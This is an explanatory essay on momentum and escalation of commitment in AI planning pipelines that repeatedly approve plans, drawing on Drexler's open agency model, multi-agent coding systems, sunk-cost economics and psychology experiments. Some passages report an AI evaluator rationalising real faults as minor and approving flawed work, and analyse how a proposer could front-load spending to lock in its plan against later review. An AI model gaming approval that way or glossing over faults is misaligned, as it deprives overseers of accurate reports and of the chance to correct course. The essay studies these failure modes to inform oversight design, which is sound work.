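# Escalation of commitment and momentum in the repeated approval of AI plans

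## Planning in repeated cycles and what momentum means

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. For example, a committee may keep funding a construction project long after overruns have made it a poor investment. One suspected cause is the sunk-cost effect, a greater tendency to continue something because money, time or effort that can't be recovered has already gone into it. The same problem may arise in AI systems that plan in rounds. In each round, one component proposes plans, another evaluates them, a person or a further component approves one, and others carry it out. If the evaluators consider the resources used in earlier rounds when they judge a new plan, the system may keep approving the same direction, even though nobody designed any part of it to do so.

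A planning cycle is one round of proposing, evaluating, approving and carrying out a plan. An approval loop is a series of planning cycles in which each cycle starts from the results and records of the one before. The evaluator is the person, group or AI model that judges a proposed plan before its approval. An incumbent plan is a proposal that continues what earlier cycles approved.

### The open agency model

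AI safety researchers call this arrangement the open agency model, which Eric Drexler set out while at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Drexler contrasted it with the "unitary agent" found in much of the earlier writing on AI risk, a single system that holds its own goals, makes its own plans, perhaps in a form nobody else can read, and acts on them. In an open agency, people prompt several generative models with goals, and the models return a variety of plans. Independent critics help to compare the plans. Other agents carry out the selected plan in small steps, under a schedule and a budget, and separate monitors report on the results so that the plan can change. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement, people choose among the plans, and AI systems advise them by identifying problems and clarifying trade-offs.

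Drexler expected the separation of roles to answer a long-standing worry that a system pursuing an open-ended goal has a reason to resist anyone who would change the goal, and a reason to gather power in the meantime. A generative model that receives its goal as a prompt will plan for a different goal when the prompt changes, so it has no standing purpose to defend. It produces many plans, most of which go unused, and no component depends on its own proposal being chosen. The agents that act have bounded tasks, with limits on time and money. Plans must also be written down, since other components carry them out, and Drexler remarks that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. The later essay goes further, claiming that the problem of corrigibility, or getting a system to accept correction, does not arise "when plans include plans for revising plans".

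Two details in Drexler's account complicate this picture. The model describes roles and relationships, and leaves open which systems fill them, so a single large model could in principle do the proposing, the criticising and the monitoring. And the prompt that goes to a planning model may contain more than a goal. Drexler's own list includes budget constraints and "sketches or precedents" that indicate the general kind of plan wanted. A precedent is a piece of the past. The components may have no lasting goals, then, while earlier decisions still reach later ones through the material the components receive. (Whether that gives the pipeline as a whole something like a purpose is a matter of dispute.)

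### One cycle, and what it leaves to the next

Suppose a company is moving an old program to a new design with an AI pipeline. Several cycles ago it approved plan A, and part of the program now runs on the new design. The pipeline must now decide whether to renew plan A or move to plan B, which targets a rival design.

The cycle begins with a prompt to move the program off the old system, keep the service running and stay within budget. Planning models return proposals, including plan A, the incumbent, and plan B. AI evaluators estimate the cost, risk and benefit of each and write a comparison. A manager reads the comparison and approves plan A. Coding agents convert the next group of modules and run the tests, and a monitoring agent reports which modules passed, which broke and what the work cost. In the next cycle, the planning models receive this report along with other material and again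 propose how to continue.

Code migration is a realistic case because AI agents now do much of it. Anthropic reported in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that individual developers at the company had migrated ten code packages in a month, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic engineer, used Claude Code to port Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The Decoder reported in *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* that the job took 64 model instances, 11 days and about $165,000, and produced more than a million lines of code. At that speed, a pipeline could go through many approval decisions in the time a human team would once have needed to prepare one review.

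Three things carry over from one cycle to the next. The most obvious is the changed state of the world. Some modules now run on the new design, the money has been spent, and other teams may have started to build on the converted parts. These changes can change how much money and effort it would take to finish plan A or to abandon it.

The written record also carries over between cycles, and in systems built on language models it serves much of the purpose that memory serves in a human team. Anthropic has described a prototype in which every cycle starts a new session in a fresh container, while the agent, when stuck on a bug, often keeps a running document of failed approaches and remaining tasks. The makers of the coding tool Cursor went further in the system that The Decoder covered. Their agents recorded decisions in shared design documents, and code that depended on a decision contained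 a compiler-checked reference to the document. Every new agent also received a "field guide", a folder of findings that earlier agents had written for later ones. Without these records each cycle would repeat old mistakes, but they also mean that a new agent starts work with the previous direction already in front of it.

Finally, the evaluator carries over from one cycle to the next. A manager who approved plan A in the spring remembers doing so in the summer, and may have told others that it would succeed. A language model has no such memory unless the record supplies one, but a model with the same weights (the numbers that training fixed) has the same dispositions in every cycle. If it overrated plan A the first time because of them, it will probably do so again, so five approvals from it are much weaker evidence for the plan than five from independent judges.

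Having a different model judge the work helps only in part. Anthropic's coding tool has a command, /goal, that keeps an agent working until a stated condition holds. According to Anthropic's documentation, a fresh model, separate from the one doing the work, decides whether the condition has been met. But the fresh model reads the working model's whole conversation so far, and it can judge only what the working model has brought up there.

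### A documented system that reviews plans

Most published multi-agent systems review finished work but not plans. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent split up the problem and 999 helpers worked on the parts, sharing tasks and notes through a database. A grader then judged the proofs they submitted. The software around the agents also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each with encouragement to keep going. That encouragement is harmless when the theorem is already known to be true, but the same reminders would push a lead agent to continue a migration that ought to stop.

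In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system for building applications that matches the planning cycle more closely. A planner agent turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The specification for a retro video game maker had 16 features spread over ten stretches of work, or "sprints". Before each sprint, the generator, the agent that writes the code, proposed what it would build and how to verify success. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two negotiated through files until they agreed. The generator started writing code only after that. The evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would and graded it, and the sprint failed if the score on any criterion was below the threshold. The agreement for the third sprint had 27 criteria.

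This process repeats proposal, evaluation, approval and execution, but it differs from Drexler's model in two ways. First, agreement between two AI agents replaces a person's choice among rival plans. Second, the evaluator checks only whether the next piece of work fits the specification, and nobody asks again whether the specification was a good idea. A migration pipeline that worked this way would examine every step of its plan without ever considering an alternative.

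Designers can build that wider question into a loop. In experiments with web pages, the same engineer instructed the generator to decide after every evaluation whether to refine its current approach or abandon it for another. By its ninth iteration, one run had produced a polished, conventional site for an imaginary Dutch art museum. On the tenth, the generator discarded that design and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors walk through. This is a single anecdote, and discarding a web page loses little work, but it shows that repeated evaluation does not have to favour the existing approach.

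The engineer also found the evaluator too lenient at first. In early runs it identified real faults, rationalised them as minor, and approved the work. This is evidence of poor judgement but not yet of momentum, because an evaluator that is lenient towards everything will approve a new proposal as readily as an old one.

Designers also remove review between cycles when it slows them down. With a stronger model, the Anthropic engineer dropped the sprints and kept a single evaluation at the end. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a system at Cursor in which a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue, and the next iteration began afresh, partly to combat "drift and tunnel vision". By the time of a second account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's team had removed the judge to keep the system simple. They relied instead on measures such as a notes file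 that agents frequently rewrote rather than added to, and a standing encouragement to change course and challenge assumptions. These measures may work well, but they leave fewer fixed points at which anyone has to ask whether the direction is still right.

### Momentum as a difference between two probabilities

That an approval loop renews plan A ten times in a row proves little, since plan A may be the better plan ten times in a row. Momentum is therefore a comparison: the probability that a plan wins approval with a history of investment behind it, minus the probability that the same plan wins approval without that history. In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given",

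momentum = P(approval | plan, history) − P(approval | same plan, no history).

Suppose an evaluator approves plan A 80 percent of the time when earlier cycles have already spent resources on it, and 50 percent of the time when the same plan is proposed for the first time. The alternative, plan B, is identical in both cases. Plan A's momentum is the difference, 30 percentage points. Even much smaller differences matter when decisions repeat. An existing plan with a 90 percent chance of approval in each round has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten independent rounds, whereas one with an 80 percent chance has about an 11 percent chance.

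Some of those 30 points may be perfectly sensible. If half the program already runs on the new design, plan A has less left to do than it had at the start, and an evaluator ought to take that into account. Unjustified momentum is the part that remains when future costs, future benefits and relevant evidence are equal on both sides of the comparison:

unjustified momentum = P(approval | prospects, evidence, history) − P(approval | same prospects, same evidence, no history).

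The second term corresponds to a hypothetical case in which the company received the half-converted program as a gift. The code, the remaining work and the test results are the same, but the company has never approved plan A or spent anything on it. If the evaluator would approve plan A 65 percent of the time in that case, 15 of the 30 points come from the better prospects and the other 15 are unjustified.

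Holding the evidence equal is hard because earlier work on a plan also produces information about it. Willison (2026) reproduced an account of the Bun port whose author had not expected the attempt to work. A few days in, a large share of the tests passed, and the author's opinion went from "this is worth trying" to "I'm going to merge this". Someone who saw the same test results, but didn't know about the days of work behind them, might reasonably have changed their mind as well. A fair comparison therefore has to include what was learned from the earlier work while hiding how much work was done.

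The earlier cycles may give evidence against a plan. Suppose that plan A would win approval half the time as a fresh proposal, but the first cycles go badly, and an evaluator with no past in the project would now approve it only 30 percent of the time. If the actual evaluator still approves it 50 percent of the time, total momentum is zero, because the history has not raised the chance of approval. Unjustified momentum is 20 percentage points, because the chance should have fallen to 30 percent. This is escalation of commitment, and anyone who looked only at total momentum would miss it. Either quantity can also be negative, for instance when an evaluator prefers novelty and abandons sound plans too early.

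Four better-known biases are easy to confuse with momentum. Anchoring is the influence of a first number or suggestion on later estimates, and it can affect a plan nobody has spent anything on. Status quo bias is a preference for the existing arrangement, even if nobody invested in it or chose it. Automation bias is a person's readiness to accept a machine's recommendation over other information, and it favours plan B just as strongly when the machine recommends it. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the apparent opinion of the person it is addressing, whatever the plan's history.

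Any of the four can add to momentum in a particular loop. If the record shows that the manager championed plan A, a model may recommend it out of sycophancy, and a manager who defers to the model may then approve it out of automation bias. This can happen even if the money already spent affects neither decision. Momentum is the resulting difference in approval, whatever produces it, so a loop can have a lot of momentum without any sunk-cost effect.

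## When earlier spending is a good reason to continue

The standard rule for deciding whether to continue a project is to compare the future costs and benefits of each option and ignore anything already spent that no option can recover. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, give the example of a man who buys a $12 ticket to a football game and then sees a blizzard begin. The $12 is gone whether he attends or not, so he should go only if he would enjoy the game more than he would mind three hours in the snow.

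Bass explains the reasoning behind the rule in *Sunk Costs* with an example. Two couples are driving to a resort, feel unwell, and would rather spend the weekend at home. One couple has paid a nonrefundable $100 deposit. The other has paid nothing but began with $100 less, so both couples now have the same money, wishes and prospects. They differ only in their past, so if the second couple should turn round, the first should too.

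But spending also changes a plan's prospects, so a plan that deserved rejection at the start can deserve approval later. Even an evaluator who follows the rule perfectly will therefore produce momentum.

### Two plans and a threshold

Suppose that plan A will be worth 9 units of money when finished and costs 10 in all, while plan B will be worth 11 and costs 7. Before any work begins, B has a net value of 4 and A has a net value of −1, so the company should choose B. It chooses A anyway, perhaps because someone underestimated the cost. Each unit it then spends on A lowers the remaining cost of A by one. After x units, the two plans compare as follows:

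future net value of A = 9 − (10 − x) = x − 1

future net value of B = 11 − 7 = 4

An unbiased evaluator switches to B if the company has spent less than 5 units on A, and continues A if it has spent more. At 6 units, for example, finishing A costs another 4 and brings in 9, a net gain of 5, while switching to B would gain only 4. The company still loses 1 unit overall, because it pays 10 for something worth 9, whereas choosing B at the outset would have gained 4. This difference of 5 units comes from the first approval, and once the company has spent 6 units, no later decision can avoid it.

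This evaluator is certain to reject A as a new proposal and certain to approve it after 6 units, so A has a momentum of 100 percentage points. All of this momentum is justified, because the evaluator would also finish A if the company had received the existing work as a gift.

Suppose a biased evaluator credits A with 0.3 for every unit already spent. A's score becomes (x − 1) + 0.3x, which exceeds 4 once x is greater than 5/1.3, or about 3.85. Both evaluators switch to B below 3.85 units and continue A above 5. Between those points, sunk costs lead the biased evaluator to continue A by mistake. At 4 units, A has a future net value of 3, but the credit of 1.2 raises its score to 4.2, just above B's. The mistake costs the company 1 unit there, and at most about 1.15 anywhere in the range. The renewals after the fifth unit would look the same from either evaluator.

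The bias does so little damage here because the spending lowers the remaining cost. When A overruns, each unit spent may lower that cost by less than one unit, or not at all. If each unit lowers it by r, the unbiased evaluator's threshold is 5/r and the biased evaluator's is 5/(r + 0.3).

| Fall in A's remaining cost per unit spent | Spending after which an unbiased evaluator continues A | Spending after which an evaluator with a credit of 0.3 continues A |
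|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.85 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 0 | never | 16.7 |

When half the spending is wasted, the range of spending over which the biased evaluator mistakenly continues grows from 1.15 units to 3.75. When all of it is wasted, the range has no upper limit. Once spending passes 16.7 units, the evaluator keeps renewing a plan that is no closer to completion than when it started, and counts each failed cycle in the plan's favor.

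If the company leaves A, it may also have to cancel contracts, retrain staff or rebuild work that other teams have based on the converted modules. An unbiased evaluator counts these switching costs because they lie in the future. If they total 2 units, B's net value falls to 2 and the evaluator continues A after only 3 units of spending.

Work that B can reuse has the opposite effect. Tests written for one new design may also work for the other. If every unit spent on A saves 0.4 units on B, the threshold rises from 5 to about 8.3. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much of the earlier work is useful only to the incumbent plan, which the invoice total doesn't show.

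### Past spending as evidence

A record of spending can also improve a forecast. Suppose the company has spent 4 units on A, but the estimate of the remaining cost has fallen only from 10 to 8. By that estimate, A now has a future net value of 1. But if the rest of the work also costs twice its estimate, finishing will cost 16 units and A's future net value is −7. *Interrogating the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Story, 2022) points out that a firm would be foolish to ignore large investments in a fruitless project, because they may be good evidence that further investment will be fruitless too.

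In some projects, a record of heavy spending without completion is a reason for optimism. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is often rational to let past spending affect a decision, partly because of the information it carries. Baliga and Ely (2011) explain this argument in *Mnemonomics*. Nobody knows at the start how much a project will cost. If the chance that the next unit of spending will complete the project rises with the total spent, then an unfinished project that has already used a lot of money probably needs little more.

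For example, a fault might be in exactly one of ten modules, with each inspection costing $1 and finding the fault worth $3. The search takes 5.5 inspections on average, so it isn't worth starting. After six inspections without success, four modules remain and the expected remaining cost is $2.50, so the search is worth finishing.

The argument fails if the chance of completion doesn't rise. If the fault may lie outside the ten modules, each clean module makes it more likely that it does, and six clean modules may be a reason to stop. Baliga and Ely cite a survey in which petroleum geologists became less willing to continue exploring as the number of dry wells grew. An evaluator has to work out which kind of project it is reviewing, and it can't tell from the amount spent.

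McAfee and colleagues also argue that limits on money and time can justify continuing. Suppose the company had 10 units and has spent 4 on plan A. The remaining 6 are exactly enough to finish A, while B costs 7. Continuing A was a mistake in the earlier calculation, but it is correct if the company can't borrow. An AI evaluator can apply this argument as easily as a person can if someone tells it the budget.

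Their remaining reason for continuing is reputation. Someone deciding whether to reverse an earlier decision will take into account that doing so may make them look incompetent. This may well explain why a manager continues, but the manager gets the benefit while the organisation pays for the project. An AI evaluator has no career to protect, but it can still consider the customers the company would lose by changing course, since that loss is an ordinary future cost.

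Baliga and Ely give another reason to consider earlier spending, and it fits AI evaluators unusually well. In their model, an investor estimates what a project will be worth, learns what it costs to begin, and starts it if the estimate is high enough. Later the investor learns what it will cost to finish. An investor who remembers the estimate should ignore the initial cost and finish the project if the remaining cost is no more than the estimate. An investor who has forgotten the estimate but remembers the initial cost can use that cost as a clue to the project's value, because a sensible investor would not have paid so much for a project worth little.

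The same reasoning applies to someone who inherits a project. Baliga and Ely's example is Lou Gerstner, who took over IBM in 1993 and continued the restructuring his predecessor had begun. On their interpretation, the inherited plan preserved information that the company had otherwise lost. They also tested the model in an experiment. Participants who could see all the relevant figures tended to abandon projects with high initial costs too readily. But those who had to rely on memory were roughly 20 to 30 percent more likely to complete a project when its initial cost had been large.

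A language model that begins each cycle in a fresh session is in much the same position as Gerstner. If the record shows what earlier cycles spent but not why, the model can reasonably infer that somebody once expected a good return. That inference is only as good as the earlier approver's judgement, and later bad news can outweigh it. It is especially weak when the earlier approver was the same model, which would have made the same errors. If the record includes the original forecast, the model does not need to make the inference.

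### Waiting, promises and stable plans

Sometimes the best reason to continue is that the company will soon learn something important. Suppose it has spent 4 units on A, which leaves A with a future net value of 3 against B's 4. The next unit of work will also reveal whether A is really worth 14 or only 4, with equal probability, so the average is still 9. If the news is good, finishing A takes 5 more units and yields a net 9. If it is bad, the company switches to B, which yields 4. The average of these two outcomes, minus the unit spent finding out, is 5.5, which is more than the 4 from switching at once.

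Economists call the extra amount option value, and it exists only if the company would switch when the news is bad. If the company would finish A regardless, its average return is only 3 and it should change to B today. Anyone can argue for "one more cycle" in every cycle, so an evaluator should accept that argument only when the proposal names the result that would end the plan and the date when that result will arrive. The same reasoning can favour a short trial of B.

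Promises are harder to fit into the forward-looking rule. If the company has promised a customer that plan A will be ready by June, breaking the promise may bring a penalty and a loss of trust, and the rule counts both because they lie in the future. But most people think that a promise matters beyond such effects. Bass describes a promise made to a dying person that nobody else knows about. If two people have the same assets, preferences and expectations, the standard theory gives them the same reasons to act, even if only one of them made the promise. It treats the two couples on the road to the resort in the same way. So if the argument against honouring sunk costs is sound, it seems to show that keeping such a promise is irrational too.

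Bass concludes that the standard theory is incomplete, but not that people should always honour sunk costs. Promises plausibly differ from sunk costs because a promise gives another person a claim, whereas nobody gains a claim to have a failed design finished just because money was spent on it. This distinction is moral, and Bass suspects that a full account would need moral theory. The practical consequence for an AI evaluator is only that the record should list promises separately from spending and say to whom the company made each promise, so that the evaluator can give weight to the promises and not to the spending.

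The philosopher Michael Bratman has also argued that stable plans help people reach long-term goals despite temptation, spare them constant deliberation, and let others coordinate with them. These benefits matter in a planning pipeline. If the estimates for A and B are close and vary by a unit or so from one cycle to the next, an evaluator that always picks the higher one may switch repeatedly and finish neither, so it is sensible to require a challenger to beat the current plan by a margin. IESE, a business school, reports a related argument by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie that people often have incomplete preferences, and that once they have made a choice they can have rational grounds for keeping to it, because this gives them consistency and stability.

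None of this justifies a margin that increases with past spending. The right margin depends on how noisy the estimates are and on what a reversal would disrupt. Doody makes a similar point about people in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*. Someone may buy an opera ticket just to have the option of going and still feel pressure to use it. Loyalty to a plan can't directly explain that pressure, because the buyer planned to go only if they felt like it.

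### Honouring the past for its own sake

In the cases so far, earlier spending matters because it affects what will happen next or gives evidence about it. Some philosophers go further and claim that it can be reasonable to honour a sunk cost even when stopping looks likely to lead to a better outcome.

Robert Nozick argues in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that the tendency to honour sunk costs is useful, and can be rational to rely on, because people often fail to do what they have judged best. Suppose you decide on Friday that you ought to attend a concert on Saturday, but expect to be too lazy to go. If you know that you tend to honour sunk costs, you can buy an expensive ticket on Friday to make it more likely that you will go. You can also show the ticket to a sceptical friend as evidence that you will be there. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004)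 adds that people who know they will have to follow through may be more careful about what they start.

A useful disposition can still produce a bad decision on a particular occasion. Doody notes that David Ramsay Steele criticised Nozick largely on this ground. In *Sunk Costs*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2004) compares such commitments to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of Chicken, which works well until circumstances change. A planning pipeline can get the benefits without training an evaluator to overvalue old spending. Its designers can fix a minimum number of cycles before the next review, or announce a schedule that other teams can rely on.

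Thomas Kelly's defence in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004) starts from the idea that a present action can't undo a past sacrifice but can determine whether it was in vain. On this view, it is reasonable to want other people's sacrifices to contribute to something valuable. When people can no longer finish a project they worked on, someone else may be able to finish it and so redeem their efforts. The past effort then provides a reason to continue that would not exist without it.

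Weatherson objects that Kelly needs to explain which past actions deserve redemption. The Boston Red Sox kept playing Tony Clark in 2002 long after it was clear that he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary, but signing a disappointing player is hardly a sacrifice that the team had a duty to redeem. Even on Kelly's own argument, effort contributes to something valuable only if the project succeeds, so the reason to continue weakens as evidence of failure accumulates, which is when escalation of commitment occurs. And if the lessons of plan A help plan B succeed, the work on A was not in vain.

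Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, accepts much of Kelly's approach but keeps the traditional view that honouring sunk costs is irrational. He counts a past investment as sunk only if nothing the person does now or later will make a noteworthy difference to its value for them. A lawyer who has recovered from addiction may have a special reason to work with young people who struggle with drugs, because the work would turn a wasted period of life into a source of insight. To that extent, those years aren't a sunk cost. The price of an unwanted concert ticket is sunk, because using the ticket doesn't make it a better purchase.

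An AI evaluator could apply Kelly's argument on behalf of people who hold the relevant preference. For example, a charity might want to complete a building that volunteers began, even at a higher cost. The evaluator should count that preference among the plan's benefits and state a limit on what it is worth. It has no basis for assuming the same preference just because a project has used a large budget, especially when most of the money went on computing time.

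Doody's own defence rests on the wish to look competent. People suffer what Doody calls diachronic misfortune when their choices lead to an outcome worse, by their own standards, than one they could have reached by choosing differently. If you buy an opera ticket and then stay at home, the misfortune is obvious, because staying at home without buying the ticket would have been better. Going to the opera hides the misfortune, because other people can't tell that you didn't want to go all along. Nobody feels pressure to wear a rented raincoat on a sunny camping trip, because wearing it wouldn't hide the fact that renting it was unnecessary.

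Doody next argues that it is reasonable to want to conceal such misfortune. People depend on cooperation, and they choose partners on limited evidence. Someone who visibly changes their mind or loses bets is a less attractive partner, even if the bets were sensible. Doody suggests that social evolution has therefore given people a desire to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves. They now have this desire for its own sake, much as they enjoy sweet things whether or not they need the calories. If the desire is reasonable and nothing outweighs it, acting on it is rational.

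One objection is that this defence changes the subject. If opera tickets exploded when unused, it would be rational to use them, but nobody would call that honouring a sunk cost. Doody replies that the real case is much more closely tied to the sunk cost, since staying at home reveals the misfortune only because the cost has been sunk. Doody also concedes that honouring sunk costs is irrational if the main aim is to make as much money as possible. This concession matters a good deal for approval loops, because a company employs an evaluator partly to find out when a bet has gone wrong, and an evaluator that continued a plan to hide this would be failing at its job. Of the philosophical defences, this one best explains human behaviour but is the least suitable for an AI evaluator.

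Past harm can also be a reason to stop. Story describes a general who may justifiably sacrifice one soldier to rescue two hostages. The first mission fails and a soldier dies. A second mission is certain to succeed, but another soldier will die. Some ethicists would compare only the lives now at stake and authorise the second mission, while others hold that there is a limit on the total harm that the goal can justify. If the second group is right, an evaluator must keep count of past harm even though nothing can reverse it, because it may rule out a plan whose future benefits exceed its future harm.

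### Spending early to secure later approval

Because completion costs are a legitimate reason to continue, a proposer can create that reason on purpose. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive, in a remark first published in 1981, on why the American nuclear programme would prevail. The executive's plan was to start building more plants without the anti-nuclear movement knowing. The executive predicted that by the time opponents challenged the licences, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody sensible would stop the work.

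Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational because sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions. They are right about the money already spent, but the partly built plant may still matter, since finishing it can cost far less than building a new one. A regulator with no sunk-cost bias might therefore let it go ahead. The executive's strategy would work better on biased regulators, but it could also work on unbiased ones.

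In the two-plan example, a proposer who favours A needs the company to spend just over 5 units before anyone seriously considers B. With switching costs of 2 units, 3 are enough. The proposer can raise those costs by scheduling first the modules on which other teams depend. Underestimating the total cost also helps. If the proposer estimates it at 4.5 units, A appears to have a net value of 4.5 and beats B. After spending the 4.5 units, the company learns that A needs another 5.5. A's future net value is then 3.5, so an unbiased evaluator would narrowly choose B, but either a switching cost of 1 unit or a sunk-cost credit of 0.3 per unit spent reverses the result.

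Drexler's planning models are supposed to have no stake in whether their own proposals win, so they should lack the executive's motive, but the effect can occur without it. A plan that happens to put its heaviest spending first will reach the threshold sooner than one that spreads its spending out, and will be harder to replace when a better alternative appears.

An evaluator can guard against part of this by predicting its own later decisions. If spending 5 units will make A impossible to displace, then approving those 5 units amounts to approving all 10, and the evaluator should compare −1 with 4. Prediction doesn't help when the cost estimate is false or money is spent without approval. The company could then threaten to cancel any plan that reached the threshold improperly. After 6 units of spending, cancelling A in favour of B would cost the company 1 unit, but a proposer who believed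 the threat would have no reason to spend early. This is Nozick's argument in reverse, because the company commits to abandoning a plan that has become worth finishing. It has the weakness that Weatherson identified. If the proposer goes ahead anyway, the company must either waste money by carrying out the threat or show the next proposer that the threat was empty.

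## Sunk-cost effects and escalation of commitment in people

The biased evaluator in the two-plan example gave plan A a credit of 0.3 for every unit already spent. Psychologists have looked for a similar credit in people since the 1970s, mostly by asking students or online participants to make imaginary business decisions. They have found it often enough to leave little doubt that it exists. But its size varies greatly between studies, and attempts to repeat the experiment that started escalation research have had mixed results.

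The sunk-cost effect and escalation of commitment often occur together, but each can occur alone. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a TV dinner on sale for $3 and then an identical one for a friend at the full price of $5. After both dinners are heated, the friend cancels, and the student must eat one and throw the other away. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 dinner. This is a sunk-cost effect without escalation, because the price already paid affects the choice, but nothing is failing and nobody is spending more money.

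Conversely, escalation can occur without a sunk-cost effect. Suppose a manager has promised the board that plan A will succeed, and renews it after bad results to avoid embarrassment. The manager might do this even if the supplier would refund everything the company has paid, in which case none of the cost is sunk.

### The radar-blank plane and the theatre tickets

In Arkes and Blumer's best-known question, students imagine they are president of an airline company that is developing a plane conventional radar can't detect. When the project is 90 percent complete, another firm starts selling a plane that also evades radar and is faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent of the research money to finish their plane. Another 60 students read that the rival plane was already on sale and that an employee had just suggested spending $1 million to develop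 one, and only 10 of them said they would start the project.

The unfinished plane therefore has a momentum of about 69 percentage points (85 percent approval against 17). Some of this may be justified, because a plane developed for $1 million in total is likely to be worse than one developed for $10 million. To account for this, Arkes and Blumer repeated the second question with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 people would start. But in this version the new plane costs ten times as much to complete as the unfinished one. A test of unjustified momentum should hold both the remaining cost and the quality of the plane equal, and neither comparison does. Even so, the rival's plane is better in every version, and differences between two inferior planes seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

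Optimism doesn't explain the difference in decisions either. New groups of students estimated the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average was 41 when the project was nearly finished and 34 when it was only a suggestion. This 7-point difference is much smaller than the 69-point difference in decisions, so many students probably wanted to finish a plane they expected to fail. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimates encouraged students to continue or came from a decision they had already made.

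An evaluator usually judges money that somebody else has spent. To test whether that matters, Arkes and Blumer changed the plane scenario so that the project belonged to a fictional company, Acme Airlines, and asked students what Acme should do. Of 58 students, 37 said Acme should finish the plane, while only 2 of 37 said it should start one, a gap of 58 percentage points. Students were less inclined to finish the plane when they were not in charge, but most of the effect remained.

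Another of their questions is weaker evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and that the two trips fell on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. In a later version, a radio station offered either trip for free, and 44 of 86 students still chose Michigan. These students had no sunk cost, so they may have assumed that the more expensive trip was better. Arkes and Blumer also used the ski question to test whether economics courses reduce the effect. Students who had recently covered sunk costs in class chose Michigan about as often as students who had never taken economics (20 of 61 against 22 of 61).

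In the theatre experiment, which used real money, Arkes and Blumer randomly charged the first 60 people who bought season tickets at Ohio University's theatre $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8. They left out six people who had come as couples and counted the tickets the others used. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 in the $13 group and 3.29 in the $8 group. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were no longer significant.

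This result is well known, but the evidence for it is weak. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences in the first half of the season were significant only on a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect in only one direction. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 discount, although it reduced the sunk cost much more. An unexpected discount may have made people think less of the plays.

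### Staw's experiment and the attempts to repeat it

Research on escalation began with an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976. He asked 240 business students at the University of Illinois to make financial decisions for an imaginary company with a consumer division and an industrial division. To vary responsibility, Staw had some students choose which division would receive $10 million and told the others that another financial officer had already chosen. He also varied the consequences by showing students five years of results in which the funded division had either recovered or declined further, while the other division did the opposite. Everyone then divided another $20 million between the divisions, and Staw measured commitment by how much went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

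Nearly fifty years later, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 online participants. They used the same procedure and registered their plan before collecting data. The table shows how much of the $20 million participants gave, on average, to the division chosen first, in millions of dollars.

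| Who made the first choice | How it turned out | Staw (1976) | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Badly | 13.07 | 8.41 |
| The participant | Well | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Another officer | Badly | 9.43 | 6.99 |
| Another officer | Well | 8.35 | 9.02 |

In Staw's study, students who had made a bad choice themselves gave the failing division almost two thirds of the new money, while the other three groups gave the division funded earlier less than half. The company had already spent $10 million in every condition, so sunk costs alone can't explain the difference. Staw concluded that people invest more in a failing choice to justify having made it.

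In the replication, participants gave more to a division that had done well than to one that had done badly, the reverse of what Staw found. Even those who had chosen the failing division themselves gave most of the new money to the other division.

The responsibility effect did replicate, however. Researchers often express such effects as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). The effect was *d* = 0.41 in the replication, close to the original 0.49. But responsible participants gave their division an extra $2.47 million after good results, which a need to justify a mistake can't explain. After bad results they gave an extra $1.42 million, a difference that Dhanda and colleagues don't report as significant.

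A simpler explanation is that people who choose a division to fund have usually judged it the better one, whereas people who inherit the choice may have disagreed with it from the start. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, report earlier evidence that such preferences can affect reinvestment without any further information about the project. They also point out that the correct amount of reinvestment in these experiments is usually unknown, so researchers use participants who inherited the decision as the standard. If the two groups hold different opinions of the project, some of the apparent escalation is only disagreement. An approval loop has the same problem, because an evaluator who approved plan A probably thought well of it for reasons that still seem good to them.

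Two other teams returned to Staw's experiment in 2021. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. Neither skill with numbers nor a tendency to reflect before answering predicted escalation. The participants spoke Polish, and Dhanda and colleagues suggest that translating the materials may have made a difference. But Dhanda and colleagues' own participants also favoured the more successful division, so translation can't be the whole explanation.

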